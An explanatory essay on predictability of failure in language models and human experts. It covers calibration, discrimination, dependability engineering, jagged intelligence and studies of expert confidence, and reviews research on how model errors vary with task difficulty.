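# Predictability of failure as a safety property: how language models and human experts fail, and how to measure where a model is reliable

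## What it means for a failure to be predictable

Predictability of failure is the degree to which an observer can tell, before relying on a system's output, whether that output is likely to be wrong. The idea comes from the engineering of dependable computers, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models do well on many demanding tasks but sometimes fail on easy ones, and their wrong answers often sound as fluent as their correct ones. A lawyer who knows that a model tends to invent court cases can look up every case it cites. If she doesn't know which parts of a brief are likely to be wrong, she has to check all of it or risk missing errors.

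### Error rates case by case

The usual measure of a system's quality is accuracy, the share of a stated set of tasks that it gets right. Suppose a hospital uses a model to copy drug doses from 1,000 letters into a database. Let p(x) be the model's error rate on a single letter x, meaning the share of results that would be wrong if the model were given that letter many times. Accuracy is one minus the average of p(x) over all the letters, and very different patterns of p(x) can have the same average. One model might have a p(x) of 0.1 on every letter, while another might have a p(x) of 1 on the 100 handwritten letters and 0 on the 900 typed ones. Both are 90% accurate. A clerk who knows that the second model fails on handwriting can copy those 100 letters himself and rely on the model for the rest, but knowing more about the letters doesn't help him with the first model, because every letter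 carries the same risk.

If q is the average error rate, and a wrong result counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the variance of the results is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both models. This variance is the sum of the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is pure chance, and the variance of p(x) across cases, which measures how unevenly the errors are spread. A clerk who knows only the average error rate, and so forecasts a 10% risk for every letter, has a mean squared forecasting error (the Brier score) of 0.09. A clerk who knew p(x) exactly would have only the chance part as error. The variance of p(x) is therefore the most that knowing where the model is weak can reduce the forecasting error. It is zero for the model with uniform risk and 0.09 for the model that cannot read handwriting. For a model that fails half the time on 200 of the letters and never on the others, it is 0.04, and the remaining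 0.05 is chance.

Nobody can measure p(x) for every possible case, so evaluators group cases and report error rates by domain, difficulty and conditions of use. These error rates make up a reliability profile. How much each group matters depends on the operational profile, which describes the tasks the system is given in actual use and how often each occurs.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the point about frequencies with a bridge. The pylons represent tasks to which a model has the right answer, and the planks between them represent its guesses about everything else. Longer planks sag more. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but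 she still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones.

The averages of 5 and 6.8 metres differ because the engineer averages over spans and the walker averages over steps. A test set drawn from the tasks people bring to a model would give the higher figure, so this part of the argument is more a criticism of badly chosen test sets than of averages. The unchanged 80% also follows from assuming that new knowledge shortens every gap by the same proportion, which training aimed at known weak spots would not do. But even if the walker knows the correct average of 6.8 metres, she doesn't know which span she is about to step on. In Gans's model, a user who can see the pylons crosses the short spans and refuses the long ones, so she gets value from a bridge that she would be right to avoid blindfolded.

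### Predictable to whom

Whether a failure is predictable depends on who is predicting and what information they have. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding, another does worse as fog thickens, and two more are affected by both conditions. For the remaining two, no simple function of road and weather predicts which journeys will go badly. A passenger who can see only how winding the road is can predict how well the first system will perform but can hardly predict the fog-sensitive one at all.

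The paper defines a system's unpredictability relative to a family of predictors and a budget of data and computing power. It is the expected penalty that the best predictor in the family, within that budget, receives when its forecasts are scored against what happens. By this definition, a system can become more predictable without changing, because somebody discovers the pattern in its errors.

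Three kinds of observer can try to predict a language model's failures, namely the user, an assessor, and the model itself. The user can draw on the task, her memory of earlier answers, and sometimes the current answer. An assessor is a separate predictor trained on records of a model's past successes and failures. It can use information the model lacks, such as whether stronger systems failed on similar tasks. Researchers can also get a confidence figure from the model itself, either by reading it from the model's internal probabilities or by prompting the model for one. Each observer can make a prediction before the model runs or after the output appears. Judging a finished output is easier, but it can be too late when the output is an action.

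These observers can disagree about the same answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and found that people's confidence generally matched the actual accuracy less well. The difference narrowed when the experimenters matched the style of explanation to the model's confidence, so users had been missing some information that was already inside the system. Users can also feel sure of where a model will fail and be mistaken. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) measures this feeling of being able to predict a system separately, after most of a small group of crowdworkers brought up predictability unprompted when asked what understanding an AI system meant to them.

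### Chance variation and undiscovered weaknesses

A wrong answer can surprise a user either because the model usually gets that task right, say nine times in ten, or because it always fails at the task but nobody had tried it before.

Chance variation arises partly because language models normally pick each next word at random from a weighted list. Switching that randomness off does not remove the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) switched it off wherever the model's provider allowed it, but agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) still often failed on one run at a task they had solved on another. The remaining causes include rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. This kind of chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast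 is 70%, which still has an expected squared error of 0.21.

The other kind of surprise has no such lower limit. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides terms for describing it. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it. A fault is "solid" if the same input reliably activates it, and "elusive" if engineers cannot systematically reproduce it. A model that misreads every handwritten 7 has something close to a solid fault, which stays dormant as long as all the letters it reads are typed.

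Rerunning the computation works against elusive faults. It is useless against solid faults, as Avižienis and his co-authors point out, because the same design will fail in the same way, so the engineer needs a second system with a separate design. Repeating a question to a language model and comparing the answers will expose a good deal of chance variation. But a stable weakness can produce the same wrong answer five times in a row, which will look like evidence that the answer is right.

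Whether a failure looks random or systematic also depends on the observer. Most of the elusive faults left in large software are systematic, but they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that nobody has managed to record. An engineer with the server logs may see a pattern in failures that look random to a user.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast of failure is usually a confidence figure attached to each answer, and these figures can be good in two separate ways. They are well calibrated if they match the share of answers that are correct, so that four in five answers marked 80% are right. They discriminate well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence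 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

A system that attaches "90%" to every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never shows which answers are wrong. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. The hospital's second model could behave this way, marking every dose "90%" while getting all the handwritten letters wrong. Poor calibration is less of a problem when confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that attached 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one would be badly calibrated if it erred often, but a user who noticed the pattern could identify every wrong answer by setting a threshold between the two figures.

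Discrimination therefore determines how well selective prediction can work, where a model answers only when its estimated chance of error is low enough and hands over the rest. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated model that is well calibrated, wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. That share falls to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In the literature the paper reviews, values for realistic factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. Some of those measurements come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old, and the exact shares depend on the distribution of confidence that the simulation assumes. Neither limitation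 changes the general point that good calibration alone does not limit how many correct answers a user must lose to avoid the wrong ones.

### The engineering background

Avižienis and his three co-authors consolidated work that a joint committee of computer engineers began in 1980. They assumed that systems fail, and they defined dependability both as the ability to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable" and as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Much of their taxonomy describes how systems fail. A system can deliver the wrong content or deliver it at the wrong time. The failure can look the same to all users or different to each, and its consequences can be minor or catastrophic. It is signalled if some mechanism detects it and raises a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. In these terms, a confident, fluent, wrong answer from a chatbot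 is an unsignalled content failure.

The design goal closest to predictability of failure is a fail-controlled system, which fails only in the ways its specification describes and only to an acceptable extent. For example, it may stop producing output instead of sending erratic values. A fail-stop system fails only by halting, and a fail-safe system has, to an acceptable extent, only minor failures. Fail-safe design therefore limits the severity of failures, which is separate from their predictability, since an operator can foresee a catastrophic failure too. The taxonomy also lists fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to cause, among the four basic means of making a system dependable.

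All of this depends on a specification, and a general-purpose language model does not have one that covers everything people ask of it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore replaces the goal of verifying that such a system always works with that of finding its "validity envelope", the largest range of conditions in which someone can forecast, with small enough error, that performance will be good enough. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stay closer to the older tradition. They argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence may no longer hold once someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools around it. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person,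 which is about as close as a language model comes to failing silent.

### Jagged frontiers and jagged intelligence

Dependability engineers worried about faults that nobody had found. Language models add a further difficulty, because people apply expectations they formed about other people and are misled. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with management consultants, introduced the image of a "jagged technological frontier" that separates tasks AI does easily from tasks that seem about as difficult but are beyond its abilities.

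Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media on 25 July 2024. His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the expression before. O'Toole (2026), who reconstructs the exchange in *Phrase*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, thinks the study probably inspired Karpathy.

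Karpathy also wrote in his post, as quoted by The Indian Express, that some things work extremely well in models and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which", whereas human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Jaggedness in this sense is unevenness relative to the usual human pattern. Some later writers drop the comparison with people. For example, *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses "jagged competence" to mean only strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs.

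Jagged errors take users by surprise because users expect a model's abilities to go together as a person's do. Someone who has watched a colleague solve equations can safely assume that the colleague can compare two decimals, but the same assumption about a language model may be wrong. Such errors can still be predictable to some people. A tester with a record of the model's answers on decimal comparisons would easily have forecast the error about 9.11, and so would a user who had read Karpathy's post.

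### Expected failures against rare surprises

Rabanser and colleagues, drawing on practice in aviation and nuclear power, hold that failing in expected ways is better than failing rarely but unpredictably. This is a strong claim because it accepts more failures in exchange for fewer surprises. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the weaker claim that the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems is preferable, and also argues for prioritizing predictability over performance.

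The weaker claim is hard to dispute as long as gaining the knowledge has no downside, because a user can always ignore it. The strong claim needs a limit, because a system that is always wrong is perfectly predictable and useless. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this when it proposes balancing predictability against performance. How many additional errors a user should accept in order to know where they fall depends on whether real users can acquire that knowledge, what they can do with it, and how much more harm an unexpected error does than an expected one. Aviation offers little evidence about how to make this trade because it demands both predictability and performance. Alongside explicit modelling of failures, the American regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For language models, the strong claim is therefore still a hypothesis.

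## How human experts fail

People who work together learn to anticipate one another's mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give several reasons why this is fairly easy. People tend to make errors at the edge of what they know. Their errors cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. Fatigue and distraction make errors more common. Errors also often come with signs of ignorance. For example, a person who is bad at calculus will tend to answer calculus questions with "I don't know". Language models, according to the same essay, make errors at seemingly random points across all topics and sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

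Schneier and Sanders base their account of how humans fail on life experience. Psychologists have tested much of their account, with mixed results. Experts do fail more often on hard and unfamiliar cases, but they also fail on tasks well within their knowledge, and their confidence predicts their errors less well than the essay suggests.

### Correlated abilities

People who score above average on a test of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory or spatial reasoning tend to score above average on tests of the other three. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and psychologists now call it the positive manifold. It is the best evidence for Karpathy's remark that human abilities are highly correlated.

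Correlations between single tests are usually moderate. If two tests correlate at 0.4, the best forecast for a person who scores one standard deviation above the mean on the first is 0.4 standard deviations above the mean on the second. The spread around that forecast is √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 1 without the first score. Knowing one score therefore reduces the typical error in predicting the other by only about 8%.

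The positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others, describes differences between people. We can infer little from it about how even one person's abilities are. It could hold in a group where everyone had some severe weakness, as long as the weaknesses were in different areas and people also differed in general ability. Scores on different tests are also positively correlated across language models, yet a model can still be jagged, or much weaker at some tasks than at others.

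People have a better reason to assume that a colleague who solves equations can compare 9.11 with 9.9. Schools teach decimals before equations, and solving equations often requires them, so hardly anyone learns to solve equations without learning decimals first. Knowing this order helps people predict what a single person can do, whereas a correlation of 0.4 is too weak for that. Such predictions work best for skills that build on each other, as in school mathematics, and less well for professional judgment, where a person can become skilled at one task without mastering related ones.

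### Where experts become reliable

Daniel Kahneman's experiments exposed flaws in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they mostly agreed. The paper sets two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must offer cues that reliably relate to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

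Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasters fail it too. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

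Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early 20th-century physician who often suspected that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how well experts perform because they had studied experts doing different kinds of task. Those who found poor performance had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found good performance had mostly studied people who work on stable problems, such as physicists. Shanteau's review found good performance among experts including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor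 performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts whose confidence can be taken at face value. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reported three experiments in which working forecasters gave probabilities. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated (in forecasting terms, "reliable") probabilities for rain and for daily maximum and minimum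 temperatures.

The forecasters' working conditions explain much of this. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1984, *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*). A forecaster in such a programme states a probability, learns within a day or so whether it rained, and repeats the process. Few doctors or judges get comparably quick and regular feedback on their predictions.

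Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate and that forecasters largely agreed with one another. Accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. An outsider deciding how far to trust a forecast therefore learns more from what it predicts than from who made it. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. This supports the claim that human errors occur on hard tasks, at least in a profession that has measured its tasks for decades.

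### Failures within an expert's field

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they showed real expertise at some tasks and little at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the norm. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. A financial analyst may estimate a firm's commercial prospects well but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein think that both the professionals and the people watching them have trouble telling where the real skill ends. This seriously limits how easily observers can guess where a person will fail, because the auditor's weak spot is inside auditing, where clients would expect competence.

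Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. With positions from real games, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. In later experiments with more players, masters kept only a small part of their advantage on random boards.

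Chase and Simon explained a chess master's memory for game positions by a store of 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns, which random boards do not contain. Random boards and game positions look alike to a spectator who doesn't play chess, so the master's sharp drop in recall on random boards would surprise them. Another chess player would see immediately that a random board could not have come from a normal game and would expect the master to recall it poorly.

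People also fail at problems that are far easier than others they can solve. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. According to Kahneman and Klein, about 50% of students at the most selective American universities get this wrong, and up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones. These students can add and subtract, and checking their answer would take seconds. Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that statisticians, including two textbook authors, made poor choices when they picked sample sizes by intuition, and ignored rules they knew.

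In both results, the wrong answer is nearly always 10 cents, so a psychologist who knows the puzzle can predict the exact mistake. But the student who makes it usually feels no doubt. Neither result fits the view that people make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge.

### Confidence on hard cases

The strongest evidence against the claim that human errors come with signs of ignorance comes from tests of doctors. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* discusses a study by Meyer and colleagues (2013) in which 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received the information in stages, from the patient's history to the final tests, and rated their confidence at each stage. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their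 average confidence was only slightly lower for the harder cases, at 6.4 out of 10 compared with 7.2.

With only two cases at each level of difficulty, the exact figures depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose. The result still separates predicting failure from the difficulty of the case and predicting it from the doctor's stated confidence, which Schneier and Sanders treat together. The failures came on the hard cases, so anyone who knew which cases were hard could have predicted nearly all of the failures on them. A colleague who knew only the doctor's stated confidence would have had almost no warning.

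Other studies of clinicians found the same pattern, with less extreme numbers. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns diagnosed 65% of easy cases and 40% of difficult ones correctly, while their confidence fell from 6.3 to 5.4. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* presented participants with seven cases. About 70% were right on the case they handled best, with an average confidence of 7.2 out of 10, and 35% were right on the worst, with an average confidence of 6.3. In both studies, confidence was lower when accuracy was lower, but the drop was far too small.

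The dermatology study that discusses Meyer's results suggests that doctors miss their own errors because judging whether a diagnosis is sound takes the same knowledge as making it. A doctor who lacks that knowledge cannot see that anything is missing. If this is right, people are worst at recognizing their errors in the areas where they make the most.

In Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), nine physicians at an outpatient clinic examined 1,531 patients with a cough and estimated each one's chance of having pneumonia before seeing an X-ray. When the physicians estimated a chance of 80 to 90%, only about one in five patients had pneumonia. Their estimates were far too high for a condition that few clinic patients with a cough have. Poorly calibrated estimates like these can still distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't.

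Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* that most earlier research on doctors' confidence measured calibration and neglected discrimination, meaning whether doctors are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. They also suspect that this research exaggerated doctors' overconfidence by using artificial cases whose difficulty poorly represents daily practice. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients with acute headaches, half of which contained at least one warning sign from official guidelines. In an online study, 52 French neurologists, emergency physicians and general practitioners decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours and marked their confidence on a scale from guessing to certainty.

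The physicians were overconfident, though less so than earlier estimates suggested, and their confidence was a reasonably good guide to which of their decisions were right. Specialty and seniority made little difference. These results come from a preprint, and the task was easier than an open diagnosis because it had only two possible answers and the guidelines defined the warning signs. Even the least accurate physician got 38 of the 60 cases right. Doctors seem to have a useful sense of when they are wrong on familiar decisions like these, but much less of one on cases like Meyer's harder pair, which nearly everybody got wrong.

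In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. They found little evidence that clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy, whatever their experience, and clinicians were sometimes underconfident. However, experienced clinicians seemed better at recognizing complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. Most of the studies used written cases, and Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in applying such results to practice. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

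### Disagreement between experts and within one expert

An expert's error is harder to predict if another expert, or the same one a week later, would have judged the case differently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) calls unwanted variation in judgments of the same case "noise". It describes a noise audit at an insurance company, in which underwriters separately set premiums for identical customers. The median difference between two underwriters was 55%, while executives had expected about 10%.

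Experts can disagree about whether a patient has a life-threatening condition. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, 127 physiotherapists assessed three virtual patients. On the easy case, 94.5% chose nonspecific low back pain, which has no identified cause. On the difficult case, 41.7% chose cancer that had spread to the spine, while 18.1% chose nonspecific low back pain. Average confidence fell from 75.7 out of 100 on the easy case to 62.6 on the difficult one, which was at least some sign that the case was harder.

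Variation within one expert is harder to see, because people rarely judge the same case twice without remembering it. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg that avoids this problem. Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from 11 test scores. He then compared each clinician with their formula on new patients, and the formula was almost always more accurate. The formulas had no information that the clinicians lacked. They did better because they applied each clinician's own weights the same way every time, while the clinician's judgments varied.

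The same consistency helps explain why simple statistical rules often match or beat professionals. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which rules were more accurate in 63, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. They warn that this doesn't prove human incompetence, because the tasks generally offered weak and uncertain cues and the rules were often wrong too.

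A client who knows that an underwriter always charges high premiums can allow for it. But if the same underwriter would have quoted a different price on another morning, knowing her habits won't reveal today's deviation, and only a second judgment or a fixed rule will reduce it. Some human error is therefore chance variation like that found in language models, although Schneier and Sanders present seemingly random inconsistency as typical of machines. They concede that people's answers to opinion polls can change drastically with the wording of the question.

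### Error probabilities for tasks and conditions

Operators of nuclear power stations use human reliability analysis to estimate how often their staff will make mistakes, because they cannot wait for accidents to find out. The analyst divides a job into tasks, gives each task a basic error probability, and adjusts that probability for the conditions in which people will do the work.

Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H, a method for estimating the probability of human error, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The method starts from an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis, such as working out why an alarm has sounded, and 0.001 for an action, such as closing a valve. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including available time, stress, complexity, training and fitness for duty. For a diagnosis, barely adequate time multiplies the error probability by 10, and degraded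 fitness, which covers fatigue, multiplies it by 5. A tired operator with barely enough time therefore has a 0.5 probability of getting the diagnosis wrong (0.01 × 10 × 5).

High stress would double the result to 1, making failure certain. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H keeps the result below 1 by using the formula pm / (p(m − 1) + 1), where p is the basic probability and m is the product of the multipliers. With p = 0.01 and m = 100, the answer is about 0.503, so adding stress to fatigue and time pressure hardly changes the estimate. This oddity shows how approximate these numbers are. Methods also disagree about the size of these effects. In HEART, an older British technique, disrupted sleep raises an error probability by at most 10%, while in SPAR-H poor fitness can multiply it by five.

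The result is a rough reliability profile for people, with error rates by type of task and working conditions. It is based on the assumption that mistakes become more frequent under conditions that a supervisor can observe beforehand, which is what Schneier and Sanders mean when they write that human errors wax and wane. The method also gives routine actions a small but positive error rate. Kahneman and Klein note that people do worse than automatic systems even in highly predictable environments, because their attention occasionally lapses. A supervisor can foresee that such lapses will happen in about one in a thousand actions but cannot predict which ones.

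### What institutions contribute

Much of experts' dependability in practice comes from the procedures around them. Schneier and Sanders give several examples. Casinos rotate their dealers, because dealers make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards. Bookkeepers enter every transaction twice, and appeal courts review lower courts' decisions. These precautions work even when people don't notice their own mistakes. Staff counting the instruments will find that a clamp is missing even if the surgeon was sure she had removed everything.

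Specialization, licensing and referral control which cases an expert sees. A cardiologist mostly sees patients whom another doctor has already judged to have a heart problem, so her operational profile (the mix of cases she sees) stays close to what she trained for. A licence shows the public that its holder has passed tests on a defined range of work. Studies with written cases remove most of this filtering, since each doctor receives every case and usually works alone. These studies may therefore be better evidence of how experts think without support than of how often patients are harmed.

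Referral, however, often depends on the expert recognizing that a case is beyond her. Aiyer and colleagues found that confidence influences whether clinicians order tests, give medication or refer a patient. In Meyer's study, more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, medical residents wanted to consult further resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The residents had some sense of difficulty, since they rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and spent more mental effort on them, but it led to few extra requests for help.

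Institutions can also supply feedback, but it has limits too. Among the interns who diagnosed easy and difficult cases, differences in confidence accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases without feedback, and 22% with feedback that included information about the case. On difficult cases, the share was 1 or 2% in every group. A short experiment is a weak test of what years of daily scoring might do, as in weather forecasting, but this one provides no evidence that feedback quickly teaches people to recognize their hardest cases.

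Kahneman and Klein found that experts know their limits best in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to give judgments outside their competence, and a structural engineer knows when a chemical engineer should take over. Liability and public track records can strengthen those consequences if someone can establish who was wrong. Kahneman and Klein also credit some physicians with sensing when a case fits no familiar pattern and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis, a skill that no checklist fully replaces.

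We cannot tell from this evidence exactly how much experts' performance depends on their credentials and how much on their task, because professions differ in their tasks, people and rules. But comparing professions suggests that credentials alone do little. Psychiatrists and court judges are rigorously selected, formally qualified and accountable to professional bodies, yet both are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Compared with weather forecasters, they lack a predictable subject and prompt, clear feedback on whether they were right.

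## How model errors are spread across domains and difficulty

Human experts fail more often on hard cases, so anyone who can recognize a hard case can foresee many of their errors. Language models also fail more often on tasks that people find harder, but they fail on some easy tasks too. Their error rates differ between subjects, and sometimes between two tasks that look nearly alike.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

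Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue a text. The others had further training to follow instructions, in many cases with human feedback. The newest, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, came out in 2023.

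The models did five kinds of task. They added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions from school to graduate level, and transformed information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Each question came in 15 phrasings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total.

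To compare difficulty across tasks, the researchers looked for a measurable feature of each task that tracked how hard people expected it to be. For addition it was the number of digits carried, for anagrams the number of letters, and for cities how little known the city was. They converted these features to a scale from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of ordinary people who would fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored about 50. Most of the people surveyed were not experts, so the scale describes what a lay user would expect.

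Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model fails more often on tasks that people find harder. Under Zhou and colleagues' measure, concordance is perfect when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. If the success rate falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, the measure equals the curve's steepest slope.

This is a stricter requirement than correlation. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over the difficulty scale and a model's success rate falls steadily from 60% on the easiest to 40% on the hardest. Difficulty and success rate then have a perfect rank correlation of −1, but knowing a task's difficulty barely helps a user forecast whether the model will succeed. The variance of the success rate across tasks is 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, out of a total variance of 0.25, so knowing the difficulty removes only a little over 1% of the squared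 forecasting error. A model that got the easier half right and the harder half wrong would have a weaker rank correlation, about −0.87, because all the tasks within each half tie on success rate, but knowing the difficulty would remove all of the forecasting error.

All the models succeeded less often as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition. But almost no model was safe to rely on at any level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and was nearly perfect only on science questions of low to medium difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions had lower difficulty concordance than raw models. This would be expected if a model improves on hard questions but still makes errors on easy ones, because its success rate then varies less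 with difficulty. Users of the better model encounter fewer errors but are less able to predict from a task's difficulty where those errors will occur.

The kind of failure also changed, from raw models often producing text that did not answer the question to later models giving plausible wrong answers. Non-answers, including refusals and admissions of ignorance, which Zhou and colleagues call "avoidance", had almost disappeared by GPT-4. Avoidance generally did not become more common on harder questions, where declining to answer would have been most useful. People who checked the models' answers missed so many errors that only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were reasonably safe.

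The claim in the paper's title depends on treating a non-answer as better than a wrong answer, because the later models were more accurate. The raw models' non-answers were also partly accidental, since rambling is not a response to the limits of a model's knowledge. Still, users can see at once that a rambling reply is useless, which they can't do with a fluent wrong answer.

### What later models changed

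The study excluded models that use software tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, as most leading models now do. Zhou and colleagues also posted dozens of examples of the same problems in four models from 2024, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures occurred but not how often.

Performance on the hardest problems has changed a lot since then. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI sorts into four tiers of difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the first three tiers and 88% in the hardest. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the hardest tier, so knowing that a problem came from that tier was enough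 to predict confidently that Opus 4.5 would fail. It hardly helps predict whether Fable 5 will fail, although the hardest tier has only a few dozen problems, too few to rule out a modest difference.

These scores do not show that easy tasks are now safe to give to a model, because a test of very hard mathematics problems includes no sums as simple as 3,913 plus 92. Zhou and colleagues used that sum to illustrate how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may still disappoint its users.

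### Difficulty as experts judge it

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from descriptions of them, and asked scientists to judge how difficult the tasks were. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, and the models could not search the web, so they could not look up the results. Each model was right on between 14 and 26% of the tasks. Human experts, each answering questions in their own subfield, were right on about 20%.

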